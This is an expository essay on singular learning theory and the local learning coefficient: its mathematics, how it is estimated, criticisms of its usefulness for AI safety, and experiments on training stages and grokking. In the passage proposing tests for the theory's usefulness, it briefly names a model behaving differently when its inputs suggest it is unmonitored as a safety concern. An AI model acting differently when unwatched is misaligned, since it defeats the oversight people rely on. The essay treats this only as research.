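# Singular learning theory as a source of safety interventions

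## What the local learning coefficient measures

Singular learning theory (SLT) is a mathematical theory of Bayesian learning that Sumio Watanabe and his collaborators have developed since about 2000. It applies to statistical models, such as neural networks, in which many different parameter settings give the same behaviour. Much of classical statistics assumes that different settings give different behaviour. In recent years a small group of researchers, many of them at the University of Melbourne or at Timaeus, an AI safety research organisation, have used the theory to study trained networks. Their main measurement is the local learning coefficient (LLC), which describes how tightly the data constrain a network's parameters around their trained values.

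The safety interest is in interventions, meaning changes to data, training or release that a developer would not have made without a measurement. Whether the LLC can support any depends first on what it measures.

### Parameters, loss and the posterior

A neural network is a function with adjustable numbers called parameters, or weights. The full list of weights is w, and its length is d, which runs to billions in large language models. Training adjusts w to lower the loss, which measures how badly the network predicts its data. SLT takes the loss to be the average negative log-probability that the network gives to the right answers. The training loss Lₙ(w) averages over n examples, and the population loss L(w) averages over the whole distribution the examples come from.

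Bayesian learning returns a probability distribution over all settings of w, rather than the single setting that ordinary training returns. It multiplies a prior φ(w), the distribution over settings before any data arrive, by the probability that each setting gives to the data. The resulting posterior is proportional to φ(w) · exp(−nLₙ(w)). Settings with low loss receive most of the probability, and their share rises as n grows.

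Textbook results about the posterior assume that different parameter settings give different predictions, and that every small change in the parameters changes the predictions at a measurable rate. The second condition concerns the Fisher information, a standard measure of how steeply predictions change as parameters move. A model that meets both conditions is regular, and with enough data its posterior settles into a bell curve around one best setting. A model that fails either is singular. Neural networks are singular. Many contain units called ReLUs, which pass on a positive input unchanged and output zero otherwise. Doubling the weights into a ReLU and halving the weights out of it doesn't change what the network computes, so different weights can give the same predictions. *Deep Learning is Singular, and That's Good* (Murfet, Wei and colleagues, 2020) shows that in feedforward ReLU networks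 the Fisher information is degenerate at every nontrivial setting of the weights. Watanabe's *Recent Advances in Algebraic Geometry and Bayesian Statistics* (2022) lists mixture models, matrix factorisations, Boltzmann machines and Markov models among other singular models.

The doubling-and-halving trick is available almost everywhere in a ReLU network, so it does little to distinguish one solution from another. Daniel Murfet, a mathematician who has led much of the work applying singular learning theory to neural networks, calls such symmetries boring in Filan's interview *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet*. The freedom that matters for the theory varies between solutions. One solution to a task may let the parameters move in many more directions without raising the loss than another solution does. This freedom is called degeneracy, and the LLC measures it.

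### Counting near-optimal parameters

Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, define the LLC by volume. Take a trained solution w₀ at a local minimum of the population loss, and draw a small ball around it. Choose a tolerance ε, and let V(ε) be the volume of all parameter settings in the ball whose loss exceeds the loss at w₀ by less than ε. As ε falls towards zero this volume shrinks, and it does so according to a law that Watanabe found:

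V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ · (log 1/ε)^(m−1)

The exponent λ is the local learning coefficient of w₀. The multiplicity m is a whole number that gives a secondary correction. In the simplest cases m equals 1 and the logarithm drops out. In a regular model λ is always d/2, where d is the number of parameters, but in a singular model it can be far smaller.

*Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026) illustrates the definition with a two-parameter example. Only the sum of the two weights, u + v, affects the output, and the correct sum is zero, so the excess loss is K(u,v) = (u + v)². Both (0, 0) and (0.3, −0.3) have zero excess loss because the weights sum to zero. The settings with K below ε satisfy |u + v| < √ε and fill a strip along the line u = −v whose width is proportional to √ε. The strip's area therefore shrinks like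 ε^½, and the coefficient is 1/2. In a regular model with excess loss u² + v², the near-optimal settings fill a disc of radius √ε and area πε, so the coefficient is 1.

Inside a ball of radius 1, at a tolerance of 0.01, the strip has an area of about 0.28 and the disc about 0.03. Tightening the tolerance a hundredfold shrinks the strip to a tenth of its area and the disc to a hundredth. A low coefficient thus means that plenty of good settings remain nearby even under a strict standard, which is why *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, interprets a small λ as low effective complexity and high degeneracy. In information terms, λ is the number of extra bits needed to specify the parameters when the permitted error halves, which is half a bit for the strip and one bit for the disc.

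In the strip, one direction is free and the other is constrained, and the coefficient is half the number of constrained directions. Real networks are more complicated. If the loss rises along some direction as the fourth power of the displacement, that direction contributes 1/4 instead of 1/2. So u⁴ + v⁴ has a coefficient of 1/2, the same as (u + v)², although the first has a single best setting and the second has a whole line of them. When two weights act in sequence, so that the excess loss is (uv)², the best settings form two lines that cross at the origin. Moving from the origin along either line leaves the loss unchanged, but changing both weights raises it. Crossings like this are the singularities that give the theory its name. The coefficient λ is again 1/2, with a multiplicity of 2.

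Valleys in the loss can differ in breadth and still have the same LLC, so it is misleading to picture the LLC as breadth. The function 100u² + 100v² has a much narrower valley than u² + v², but both have a coefficient of exactly 1, because the factor of 100 changes the constant c and not the exponent. Measures of curvature do depend on that factor, but they also change when someone rewrites the same network in different coordinates. Lau and colleagues prove that the LLC does not change under any smooth, invertible change of variables.

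### Free energy and internal model selection

Volume matters to a Bayesian because the posterior probability of a region depends on how many good settings the region holds as well as on how good they are. To find the total weight of the region around w₀, add up φ(w) · exp(−nLₙ(w)) over all the settings in it. The factor exp(−nLₙ(w₀)) is common to every term. What remains is appreciable only for settings whose loss exceeds the minimum by no more than about 1/n, and these occupy a volume of roughly V(1/n), or n^(−λ) up to a constant. Taking the negative logarithm of the total gives the local free energy:

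Fₙ ≈ nLₙ(w₀) + λ log n

This is a sketch of the argument. Watanabe's proof assumes technical conditions and derives the smaller terms, the largest of which grows only as log log n. In the strip example, the sum can be computed exactly and equals ½ log n plus a constant.

For a regular model, λ is d/2 and the formula becomes the Bayesian information criterion, a standard tool for choosing between models. For a network with a billion parameters and a million examples, the criterion's penalty would be almost seven billion, so anyone relying on it would never choose a deep network. Murfet and colleagues call this reasoning a serious mathematical error, because the value d/2 holds only for regular models.

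Now compare two solutions A and B that training might reach. The region with the lower free energy has the higher posterior probability, and subtracting one free energy from the other gives the log odds:

log [P(A) / P(B)] ≈ n · (loss of B − loss of A) + log n · (λ of B − λ of A)

If the losses are equal, the first term vanishes and the solution with the lower coefficient gets more probability. In SLT, this is called internal model selection. It resembles Occam's razor, but the preference for simplicity arises because more parameter settings implement the simpler solution, not because anyone added it by hand.

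When n = 1,000,000, log n is about 13.8, so a gap of 10 between the coefficients contributes 138 to the log odds, which amounts to near certainty if nothing else differs. But a loss gap of only 0.001 contributes 1,000. This coefficient gap therefore outweighs a difference in loss only when the losses are within about 0.00014 of each other.

The balance also shifts as data accumulate, because the loss term grows in proportion to n and the complexity term only with log n. Suppose A's learning coefficient is lower by 10 and its loss is higher by 0.001. Most of the posterior is on A up to roughly 117,000 examples, and on B beyond that. Because the log odds keep growing, the shift is abrupt on the scale of the whole dataset. *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers* (Hoogland, Wang and colleagues, 2024) uses such jumps from simpler, less accurate solutions to more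 complex, more accurate ones as its model for stages in the training of real networks.

That step from Bayesian learning to real training is an analogy. The theorem concerns the posterior, but developers train networks by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which follows the slope of the loss and never computes a posterior. Wang and Murfet (2026) write in *Patterning* that the match between SGD and the posterior has some theoretical and empirical support but remains a hypothesis. The theory's best-known result on generalisation also concerns the posterior. Murfet and colleagues explain that a Bayesian who averages predictions over the whole posterior can expect an error of about λ/n on new data from the same distribution. For a single trained network, a different and usually larger constant replaces λ.

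### Estimating the coefficient

The exact LLC is known for few models. The general method for computing it requires resolution of singularities, a construction from algebraic geometry that is intractable for ordinary networks. *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (2026) gives an algorithm for models with two parameters, and it always terminates. *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2026) derives upper bounds for networks with three layers. The largest networks with known exact values are deep linear networks, which only multiply matrices. Researchers therefore have to estimate the LLC of a language model.

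The estimator starts from a result in Watanabe (2012), *A Widely Applicable Bayesian Information Criterion*. Soften the posterior by multiplying the loss in its exponent by β = 1/log n, a factor that physicists would call an inverse temperature. Under this softened posterior, the average of nLₙ(w) agrees with the free energy to leading order. So the average must be about nLₙ(w₀) + λ log n, and solving for λ gives the formula that Lau and colleagues use:

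estimated λ = nβ · (average loss of the samples − loss at w₀)

The estimate is the average rise in loss when the trained parameters are disturbed in a controlled way, multiplied by nβ. If the loss hardly rises, the solution has a lot of freedom and the estimate is low. For the strip, under a distribution proportional to exp(−nβ(u + v)²), the average of (u + v)² is 1/(2nβ), and multiplying by nβ gives the correct value of 1/2.

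Lau and colleagues draw the samples with stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), a noisy form of gradient descent. The sampler starts at w₀. Each step combines a small move down the slope of the loss, computed on a small random batch of data, with a pull back towards w₀ and random noise that keeps the sampler from settling at the bottom. The researcher discards an initial stretch of the path and averages the losses along the rest. For a language model with about three million parameters, Hoogland and colleagues needed about 200 hours on one A100 graphics processor to cover all the saved checkpoints of a training run.

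Besides the step size, the researcher has to choose the temperature, which controls how far the samples move into regions of higher loss. Since the inverse temperature β always appears multiplied by n, Hoogland and colleagues treat nβ as an effective dataset size. With a million examples, Watanabe's choice of β makes nβ about 72,000. That requires very small steps and long runs, so for their language models they replace n with the batch size of 100, which makes nβ about 22.

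The localization strength, γ, sets how strongly the sampler is pulled towards w₀. The pull is needed because the coefficient describes one solution, and the sampler would otherwise move away from it. If the pull is too weak, the sampler can drift into a neighbouring region of lower loss, and the estimate may even be negative. A pull that is too strong outweighs the slope of the loss, so the samples reflect the pull more than the shape of the loss.

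Ji and colleagues give a formula for how the two settings interact when the loss rises quadratically. A direction with curvature μ contributes ½ · nβμ / (γ + nβμ) to the estimate. The strip has one constrained direction, with curvature 4, and a true coefficient of 0.5. The estimate is 0.499 when nβ is a hundred times γ, 0.4 when the two are equal, and 0.02 when nβ is a hundredth of γ. Directions with curvature much greater than γ/(nβ) therefore count as constrained, while those with much smaller curvature hardly count at all. Two estimates are comparable only if they use matching settings.

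Lau and colleagues found that LLC estimates closely followed the known values on deep linear networks with up to 100 million parameters. No theorem guarantees this accuracy for networks in general, and *From Global to Local* (Hitchcock and Hoogland, 2025) describes the success of the samplers as an open theoretical problem. It adds that many applications need only the changes in the LLC, over training for instance, and not its absolute value. Lau and colleagues made such a relative comparison with ResNet18, an image classifier, which they trained repeatedly while varying the learning rate, batch size or momentum of SGD. Most runs reached a training loss of zero, so the loss did not distinguish them, but LLC estimates were lower for settings known to push training towards simpler solutions. Those settings also gave higher accuracy on test images.

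### A description of one solution

A solution with a lower LLC is "simpler" only in a narrow sense. Lau and colleagues illustrate this with an artificial model that has one parameter, w, between 0 and 1. At w = 1 the model computes the identity function, which is intuitively simple. At w = 0 it returns values from a random lookup table. In between, it blends the two, giving the identity function weight w⁸ and the table weight 1 − w⁸. Near w = 0, w⁸ is so flat that changing w has almost no effect on the output, so the lookup table has a coefficient of 1/16, compared with 1/2 for the identity function. The random table is therefore simpler by this measure, because this particular model can represent it more easily. Lau and colleagues consider the example contrived and suspect that the LLC is closer to ordinary notions of complexity in real networks, but they leave that for future work.

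The coefficient also depends on the data. If the distribution that defines the loss changes while the parameters stay the same, directions in parameter space that had no effect on the loss may start to affect it. Wang and Murfet build on this dependence, using rates of change they call susceptibilities to work out which training examples to reweight.

An LLC estimate describes one trained solution on one data distribution, and measures how much freedom the data leave to the parameters. It does not measure whether the network's behaviour is wanted or dangerous. If the estimate rises from 30 to 40 between two checkpoints, the data now constrain the solution more tightly, but the developer can't tell from the estimate alone whether to continue the run, stop it or change the data.

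## The sceptics' doubt and what would answer it

Critics who ask why a developer should care about the learning coefficient have raised three different doubts. Some doubt that SLT describes the way engineers really train networks. Others accept the description but doubt that it adds much to what researchers already knew about neural networks' preference for simple functions. A few grant both points and still can't see what a developer would do differently. These doubts about realism, novelty and use need different answers. A better theorem about SGD, for example, would help answer the doubt about realism but not the one about use. Only the doubt about use bears directly on interventions, and fewer people have stated it than the volume of criticism suggests.

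### Doubts about realism

*Initial Quick Thoughts on Singular Learning Theory* (2025), a blog post whose author claims no deep knowledge of the field, objects that training never gets close to a minimum of the loss. If so, arguments about a tiny neighbourhood of a minimum don't apply to training. Dmitry Vaintrob also objects, in *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning*, that the theory's approximations can be badly wrong with finite data.

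The blog post also suggests a repair. SGD computes each step from a small random batch of examples, so its steps are noisy. A higher learning rate increases the noise and a larger batch reduces it. Once the differences in loss between neighbouring settings become smaller than the noise, those settings are interchangeable in practice, even if they compute slightly different functions. SLT-style reasoning might then apply well before training reaches a minimum. The post offers this as a conjecture and urges SLT researchers to study the noisy case more closely.

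The gap between theory and training also comes up in *Singular learning theory and bridging from ML to brain emulations*, where kave and Garrett Baker discuss phase transitions, the abrupt shifts of the posterior from one solution to another. Baker, who hopes to build a theory of alignment on SLT, concedes that the theory can't yet describe the training process well. It covers only the addition of data. When kave asks why a rapid shift should lead to a network that generalises better, Baker eventually answers that it doesn't always.

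In the earlier example, the two solutions' losses differ by 0.001 and their coefficients differ by 10. Expected error is roughly L + λ/n, so the more complex solution does better on new data once n passes 10/0.001, or 10,000. The posterior moves to it only at about 117,000 examples, so the shift reduces error on new data. In Baker's bad case, the shift comes before the break-even point and error on new data rises. The two leading terms of the free energy can't produce that case, because they place the shift at the break-even point multiplied by log n. Smaller terms, such as the prior's contribution, would have to cause it. Someone who detects a transition in a real network would still need to check whether it raised or lowered error on new data.

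kave is asking for an explanation here, and doesn't claim that phase transitions are useless to know about. The same goes for a sympathetic review of the post in which Timaeus introduced developmental interpretability, its programme of studying networks through the stages of their training. The reviewer missed two things: an account of how ideal Bayesian inference relates to SGD, and an explanation of what sets neural networks apart from other singular models. The reviewer also wasn't convinced that phase transitions should be the central object of study, and would have given that place to generalisation, on the grounds that safety methods have to generalise correctly themselves. That is a complaint about emphasis from someone who thinks the theory could matter a great deal.

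### Doubts about novelty

The most detailed criticism is Joar Skalse's *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* (2023), which addresses the old puzzle of why neural networks generalise. A network with 500,000 parameters, trained on 50,000 images of handwritten digits, usually does well on new images, although the same network could have fitted random labels. Skalse argues that the posterior's preference for a low learning coefficient explains this only if a low coefficient goes with a simple function, and that nothing in the theory guarantees that it does. Some expositions of SLT had given the impression that the preference was enough to solve the puzzle.

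Skalse's illustration is a polynomial model with 15 parameters. A single parameter multiplies x⁴, a product of two multiplies x³, and so on down to the constant term, which is a product of five. The only data point is x = 1, y = 1, which the functions 1, x, x², x³ and x⁴ all fit. The constant function is intuitively the simplest, but according to Skalse x⁴ has the lowest learning coefficient, so the model should be biased towards it.

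The example doesn't work as stated. With one data point, the loss depends only on the polynomial's value at x = 1. That value always changes at a constant rate with the parameter on x⁴, so all five solutions have the same learning coefficient, 1/2. With enough data to fix the whole polynomial, they still tie, at 5/2. The posterior then favours x⁴, but only through the multiplicity m, which has a much weaker effect than the learning coefficient. Skalse's general point still holds, though, because the artificial model of Lau and colleagues, with its low-coefficient lookup table, has the kind of mismatch the example was meant to show.

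Skalse argues that SLT predicts good generalisation relative to the prior built into the model, which is informative only if that prior suits the problems people actually have. Skalse instead attributes generalisation to the parameter-function map, the rule that assigns a function to each setting of the weights. In neural networks, far more settings seem to produce simple functions than complicated ones. Skalse argues that anyone who assumes this can explain generalisation directly, without SLT.

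This doubt is mainly about novelty. Skalse also questions how realistic the theory is, since its theorems rely on the limit of infinite data and a smooth loss. But Skalse rejects the most common objection to its realism, that gradient descent is not Bayesian sampling, and thinks the two are close enough for the difference not to matter much.

Murfet argued in the comments that SLT comes close to settling how a model with more parameters than data points can generalise at all, but agreed that it is far from explaining why neural networks in particular generalise so well on natural data. Skalse replied that this was exactly the criticism. Patrick Foré of the University of Amsterdam objected on different grounds, saying that the learning coefficient already depends on the parameter-function map and that SLT does answer the Bayesian question about generalisation, though most deep learning researchers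 are asking a different one.

Skalse also made concessions in these exchanges, agreeing that the polynomial was artificial and that in real neural networks a low coefficient almost certainly does go with simplicity. Watanabe's theorems are true and far from trivial, and the dispute is over how much they explain. Skalse expects SLT to be of some help with phase transitions and with grokking, where a network that has memorised its training data suddenly starts to generalise. In the post, Skalse also describes understanding why networks prefer some functions to others as very useful for alignment. Skalse's position therefore gives little support to the view that a correct theory would leave developers with nothing to do.

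Ege Erdil had raised the doubt about novelty five months earlier, in *My impression of singular learning theory* (2023). Erdil treats a network as a map from a finite set of parameter settings to functions. If many settings give the same function, training is more likely to find that function, and such functions tend to be simple. This argument needs only counting, and Erdil wanted to know what algebraic geometry adds.

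One reader offered a model that computes θ₁θ₂x, where the right output is always zero. Every setting with θ₁ = 0 or θ₂ = 0 gives this output, and SLT favours the crossing point (0, 0) over a setting such as (0, 1). Erdil accepted this but asked why it mattered when both settings compute the same function. The reader replied that training stops before it reaches a perfect setting. If both parameters are 0.1 too high, the model's slope is 0.01 near (0, 0) and 0.11 near (0, 1), so it helps to know which setting training was approaching. That seems a fair answer for this model. Erdil still couldn't derive any new prediction about neural networks, and pointed out that if the fine geometry were essential, the move to lower-precision arithmetic should have made networks generalise worse.

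If Erdil is right that SLT makes no new predictions, it can hardly change anyone's decisions. But even many new, correct predictions would not change decisions if they were about quantities that no developer needs to know.

### The doubt about use

In Olli Järviniemi's *Dialogue introduction to Singular Learning Theory* (2024), Bob explains the theory to Alice. Near the end, Alice observes that one can plot the learning coefficient during training and notice that something has changed, "but what then?" Järviniemi later admitted to having no great answers to her closing questions.

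A reader objected in the comments, while warning of low confidence and little familiarity with the field. Even supposing that training is random sampling from the posterior, the reader couldn't think of a plausible and substantial way for SLT to reduce the risk of an AI takeover. The published experiments didn't change the reader's mind, because they all dealt with questions that direct testing could settle. Hoogland and colleagues, for instance, used the LLC to study when abilities emerge in a small language model, but testing the saved checkpoints would also show this. The hard cases for safety are those where direct testing fails, and the reader saw no resemblance between them and the experiments.

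Another worry is that the behaviours that matter for safety may not arrive in sharp transitions. A network might instead learn them through small changes spread across many of its parameters and much of its training, which average out into a smooth curve. A tool for finding sharp changes would then miss them.

This doubt is only about whether SLT is useful, separate from the other two doubts, and it is the one the research programme has to answer to justify interventions. It is also modest. The reader thought it reasonable for some people to work on SLT, and found the experiments good evidence that the theory makes correct predictions, but not evidence that it is useful.

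A mathematician from the programme replied that the case for SLT in alignment is the case for Bayesian statistics. Engineers now choose data and let a learning process set the parameters, rather than designing AI systems part by part, so anyone who wants to control the result should understand how that process works. Many solutions will have the same low loss and the same good scores on safety tests, and the data don't fully determine which of them does what the developers intended. The learning coefficient is a natural place to start, because it governs which of several equally good solutions gets the most posterior probability.

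On this account, the experiments were meant to calibrate the instrument. Researchers tested it where they could check its readings by other methods, as one would with any new instrument, so it's no surprise that those methods would have worked too. This is a good reply to the charge that the experiments were pointless, but it doesn't identify a use for the instrument, and the mathematician conceded that its usefulness had yet to be proven. When asked what would count as evidence, the sceptical reader said that a notable improvement in predicting how models behave after training would shift their view considerably, even if it worked only in some cases.

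In Filan's interview, Murfet admits to having at first told a colleague that SLT was probably no use for alignment, then gives a fuller account of the hoped-for payoff. The account starts from an argument by the alignment researcher Nate Soares that a system's capabilities may carry over to new situations better than its alignment does. Murfet restates this in terms of data. Some patterns, such as arithmetic, explain many different observations, and training may write them deeply into a network. The patterns developers add to make a model behave well, for example by training it on human preferences, may be shallower. If the model receives inputs unlike its training data, the shallow patterns could break while the deep ones survive.

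A developer who relies on training data to make a model safe would therefore want to know which structures are deep and which are shallow. Murfet thinks SLT could in time measure this, by adding to the LLC new quantities that measure how well a structure withstands changes in the data. A developer who found that a model's good behaviour was shallow could then keep training the model or withhold it from release. But no such measurement existed at the time of the interview, and Murfet said it was "hard to say right now" how the understanding would help with alignment.

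The other benefit Murfet mentions is to arguments about which solutions training tends to find. Some alignment researchers have reasoned as if training favoured the program with the shortest description, and drawn worrying conclusions. Murfet objects that the posterior favours degenerate solutions, which can be redundant as well as short. Instructions that still work after a small copying error may be favoured over shorter ones that don't. This might correct some people's expectations about what training produces, but that is far from changing a training run.

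Baker hopes for more from SLT, though *My hopes for alignment* acknowledges that it is an improved theory of learning, not natively a theory of alignment. Brains and AI systems both learn, so a sufficiently developed version of the theory might relate the goals that one learning process produces to those that another produces, and bound how far apart they can be. If one process were a human brain's and the other an AI system's, the bound would amount to a guarantee of alignment. Neither the bound nor the theory of brains it would require exists, so developers cannot act on this for now either.

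### Steam engines

In *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety* (2025), Jesse Hoogland of Timaeus defends the programme by comparing AI developers with the builders of early steam engines, who improved their machines by tinkering and kept raising the pressure without knowing quite how they worked. After a boiler on a steam packet exploded at Norwich in 1817 and killed ten people, a House of Commons committee recommended safety valves, pressure tests, and wrought iron in place of cast iron. Thermodynamics followed some decades later and explained what the engine builders had been doing. Hoogland suggests that AI safety now has its equivalent of valves and pressure tests, in guardrails and evaluations of dangerous capabilities, but still needs a theory comparable to thermodynamics.

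The safety measures in this story came before the deeper theory, which is awkward for the conclusion. Hoogland dates that theory to between two and five decades after the committee, which fits the usual chronology. Sadi Carnot published his analysis of heat engines in 1824, and Clausius and Kelvin stated the second law of thermodynamics around 1850. The committee needed little theory for its rule on valves, which based the safety margin on a test. Each boiler was to have two valves, and each valve was to open at a third of the pressure that the boiler had withstood in testing.

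The evidence suggests that thermodynamics did not take over afterwards either. Safety in Engineering's *Learning from Ignorance* (2022), a short history of pressure-vessel failures, describes progress from the second half of the nineteenth century as largely empirical for many decades, with designers and operators learning from their own and others' accidents. Scientific American's *Boiler Explosions* (1869) attributed a very large share of explosions to carelessness and mismanagement, such as letting a valve stick, rather than to how the boilers were built. Thermodynamics limits how much work an engine can get out of heat, but whether a boiler bursts also depends on the strength of its plates, the state of its valves and the attention of its crew.

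Science did contribute in other ways. Nancy Leveson, an expert on software safety, had already drawn lessons for programmers from the same history, in a paper that *Steam coming out of your subroutines?* describes. *High-Pressure Steam Engines and Computer Software*, a discussion of her paper on a mariners' forum, quotes the historian John Burke on the Franklin Institute in Philadelphia, which ran experiments on boilers in the 1830s. Burke credits its investigators with positive findings on equipment such as the gauge cock, a tap for checking the water level. This research studied boiler failure directly, so its counterpart in AI safety, if it has one, is probably the direct study of how models misbehave, more than a general theory of learning.

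Hoogland could answer that AI developers may not be able to learn from failures the way boiler engineers did. A boiler explosion killed the people nearby, and engineers learned from it. If the worst failures of AI are much larger, someone has to foresee them, and foresight requires theory. Hoogland does ask whether people can prevent such failures before they run into them. This argument is a serious reason to want a theory of generalisation, but it depends on a difference between AI and steam engines, so the history of steam engines can't be evidence for it. That history does support the weaker claim that a deep theory can arrive late and still transform a technology. *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety* goes on to describe physicists who now design some materials to a specification, but the idea that SLT will do the same for training is a forecast.

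### A test with four parts

None of the replies so far includes an example of something a developer did, or would do, because of an SLT measurement. Such an example would answer the doubt about use if it had four features.

An answer to the sceptics needs to name a specific decision, such as which of two checkpoints to release, whether to remove a set of examples from the training data, or whether to stop a run a week early. "Understanding training better" doesn't count as a decision. The decision should have a default, which is what the developer would have done without the measurement from singular learning theory.

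The measurement then has to change the decision. An LLC estimate does this if it leads the developer to release the earlier checkpoint when they would normally have released the later one. If the developer had already chosen the earlier checkpoint because users complained about the later one, the estimate didn't change the decision, even if it agrees with it. Results that researchers interpret after the fact are weak evidence here, because it's easy to come up with an explanation that connects a curve to something already known.

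The result also has to be better than what an easier method gives, to answer the sceptics' objection that one could test the model directly. Running both checkpoints on a few thousand test questions is usually quick, while estimating the LLC takes a lot of compute even for a small language model. The comparison should also include simple alternatives, such as filtering the data by hand or watching the loss. An SLT measurement could still prove better by finding something the tests miss, as its proponents hope, but showing this requires running the comparison.

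Finally, the outcome has to be a safety property, such as how often a model helps with dangerous requests or whether it behaves the same when its inputs suggest it isn't being monitored. A lower loss or a tidier internal structure doesn't qualify without evidence linking it to such behaviour. The requirement matters because, by Hoogland's own argument, alignment techniques are ordinary deep learning techniques with different data, so a method that gives developers finer control over training will work just as well for making models more capable as for making them safer.

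## Detecting stages of training: when to stop or step in

An LLC measurement could change a developer's decision about when to stop a training run or step in and alter it. The developer would save copies of the model, called checkpoints, at intervals and estimate the LLC at each one. Plateaus and jumps in the estimates would divide the run into stages. The developer would then find out what the model had learned in the latest stage and decide whether to continue, stop or alter the run. By default, developers train for the planned number of steps unless the loss or a scheduled test gives them a reason not to.

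### Finding a stage boundary

Hoogland and colleagues worked through most of this procedure on a language model with about 3.4 million parameters, trained for 50,000 steps. They saved a checkpoint every 10 steps but used only one in ten for most of their analysis. The theory defines the LLC at a minimum of the loss, and a model in mid-training is rarely at one. The estimates were still stable as long as the sampler's pull was strong enough, but why this works is an open question.

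To find the boundaries, they fitted a smooth curve to the estimates and looked for points where its slope against the logarithm of the training step fell to about zero. The result depends on how far apart the checkpoints are, how much the curve is smoothed and how flat a plateau must be to count. Once a researcher has made these choices, a program can find the boundaries without further judgement.

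The method divided the run into five stages. In the first 900 steps, the model learned which token (a word or part of a word) tends to follow which. By step 6,500, it had learned common sequences of three or four tokens and had begun to use information about each token's position. Two kinds of attention head, a component that lets the model draw on earlier tokens, then developed. Between steps 6,500 and 8,500, some heads increasingly attended to the token just before the current one. Between steps 8,500 and 17,000, other heads became induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict that the token that followed it will follow again. The model became better at predicting the name Dursley, which it reads as three tokens, after the name had appeared once in a passage. This ability to learn from the text at hand is called in-context learning. Hoogland and colleagues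 found no significant change in the last stage, from step 17,000 to the end.

The loss curve doesn't show these boundaries clearly. Tests of the separate abilities did show the changes, but the researchers had to know what to test for, which they did from earlier work on induction heads. The best argument for using the LLC as an alarm is that measuring it requires no such knowledge, so it might detect a change that nobody had thought to test for, although someone would still have to work out what the change was.

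### Warning or hindsight

A plateau is hard to recognise while it is happening. When the curve flattens, only later checkpoints show whether it will turn down or resume its climb. The smoothing also uses later estimates. So a developer watching the run could not have identified the published boundary at step 6,500 until later. The delay probably grows during training, because the method measures slope on a logarithmic scale. If confirming a boundary takes a further 10% of the training so far, the developer waits 90 steps at step 900 and 1,700 steps at step 17,000.

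The language model's LLC did fall before in-context learning appeared, but a falling LLC doesn't always mean that in-context learning is coming. In the language model, the fall came between steps 6,500 and 8,500, just before the induction heads formed, so it could have given up to 2,000 steps of warning. Hoogland and colleagues also trained a one-layer model, and its LLC fell between steps 400 and 900 even though it couldn't form an induction circuit, which needs heads in two successive layers. In both models the fall preceded a visible bump in the loss. That pattern may be more dependable, but the researchers noticed it after the fact.

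Repeated runs give some idea of how often a boundary might be misleading. The first four stages appeared in all five runs of the two-layer model, each with a different random starting point. In three of the runs, the method also split the last stage into further stages. Estimates are noisy that late in training, and Hoogland and colleagues draw no conclusions from the extra boundaries, but a developer who paused at every boundary would have paused at these too.

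Research on grokking, or sudden late generalisation, provides better evidence of a warning. In *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026) trained a network of about 163,000 parameters to add numbers modulo 53, as on a clock with 53 hours. They used 40% of the 2,809 possible sums for training and made 100 runs with different random seeds. In their standard set-up, they saved a checkpoint after every 100 passes through the training data. The network soon got the training sums right but for a long time did badly on the rest. The LLC, estimated from the training sums alone, rose and then fell, peaking before the sharp improvement on unseen sums.

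A measurement that predicts generalisation without held-out data could be valuable, but simpler methods also did well here. Accuracy on the unseen sums shows the improvement directly. The trace of the Hessian, a standard measure of the loss's average curvature, also peaked beforehand. It stayed close to the LLC until the network had generalised, after which the LLC kept falling while the curvature rose. The LLC therefore had no evident advantage over curvature for predicting when the network would generalise.

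The published curves are averages over the 100 runs, so they don't show how much warning a developer would get in a single run. It would also help to know whether the LLC peaks in the same way in networks that never generalise. Cullen and colleagues found that higher learning rates went with lower LLC peaks and less delay before generalisation, which suggests that a developer might respond to a high LLC by raising the learning rate. However, they chose each rate before training started, so they didn't test this.

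### When an earlier checkpoint is better

Stopping early makes sense only if further training makes a model worse in some way that matters. Hoogland and colleagues observed this in a transformer (the type of network behind language models) with about 52,000 parameters, which they trained on a regression task. Each sequence contained several worked examples of a hidden linear rule, and the model had to use them to predict the next answer. They trained it for 500,000 steps and estimated the LLC at 190 checkpoints. Between steps 1,000 and 40,000, the model learned to use the examples. From then until step 320,000, it kept improving on typical sequences but became less accurate on inputs much larger than usual. The LLC fell substantially over the same period, while many weights in the normalisation layers shrank to zero.

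A developer who cared about large inputs would have preferred a checkpoint from around step 40,000, where the LLC curve has a boundary. But the loss curve clearly shows the same boundary, and a test on large inputs would have shown the decline directly. Hessian statistics, which measure curvature, revealed only one of the run's four boundaries.

Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, studied a more serious loss of generality. They trained transformers with 2.65 million parameters on the same kind of task for 150,000 steps, saving 2,203 checkpoints from each run. Each model's hidden rules came from a fixed set of between 1 and 32,768 rules, except for one model that saw new rules throughout. A model can solve this task by ridge regression, a general method that also works for new rules. It can instead memorise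 the set and work out which rule fits the examples. This is more accurate on the training distribution but fails on new rules.

Models trained on 16 to 128 rules first approached the general method and then shifted to memorisation. Their errors on new rules were smallest at step 2,570 with 16 rules, step 9,200 with 64 rules, and step 14,700 with 128 rules, the last of which was less than a tenth of the way through training. No fixed stopping time would have suited them all, so a developer who wanted the general method would have needed some measurement to decide when to stop.

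Carroll and colleagues located these turning points using the error on new rules, not the LLC. They also plotted how the models' outputs changed during training, using principal component analysis, which compresses many variables into a few. The plots show a detour towards the general method. But even a random walk can produce turning points in such plots, so the researchers trusted the detour only because the error on new rules agreed with it.

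In the main analysis, they estimated the LLC only for fully trained models, to explain the detour. They argue that, because of the trade-off between loss and complexity in the free energy formula, training first favours the general method, which is simpler, and later the memorising solution, which is more accurate. The estimates partly support this. The memorising solution's LLC rose with the number of rules and overtook the general method's at about the number of rules where the detour began, but it unexpectedly levelled off above 32 rules.

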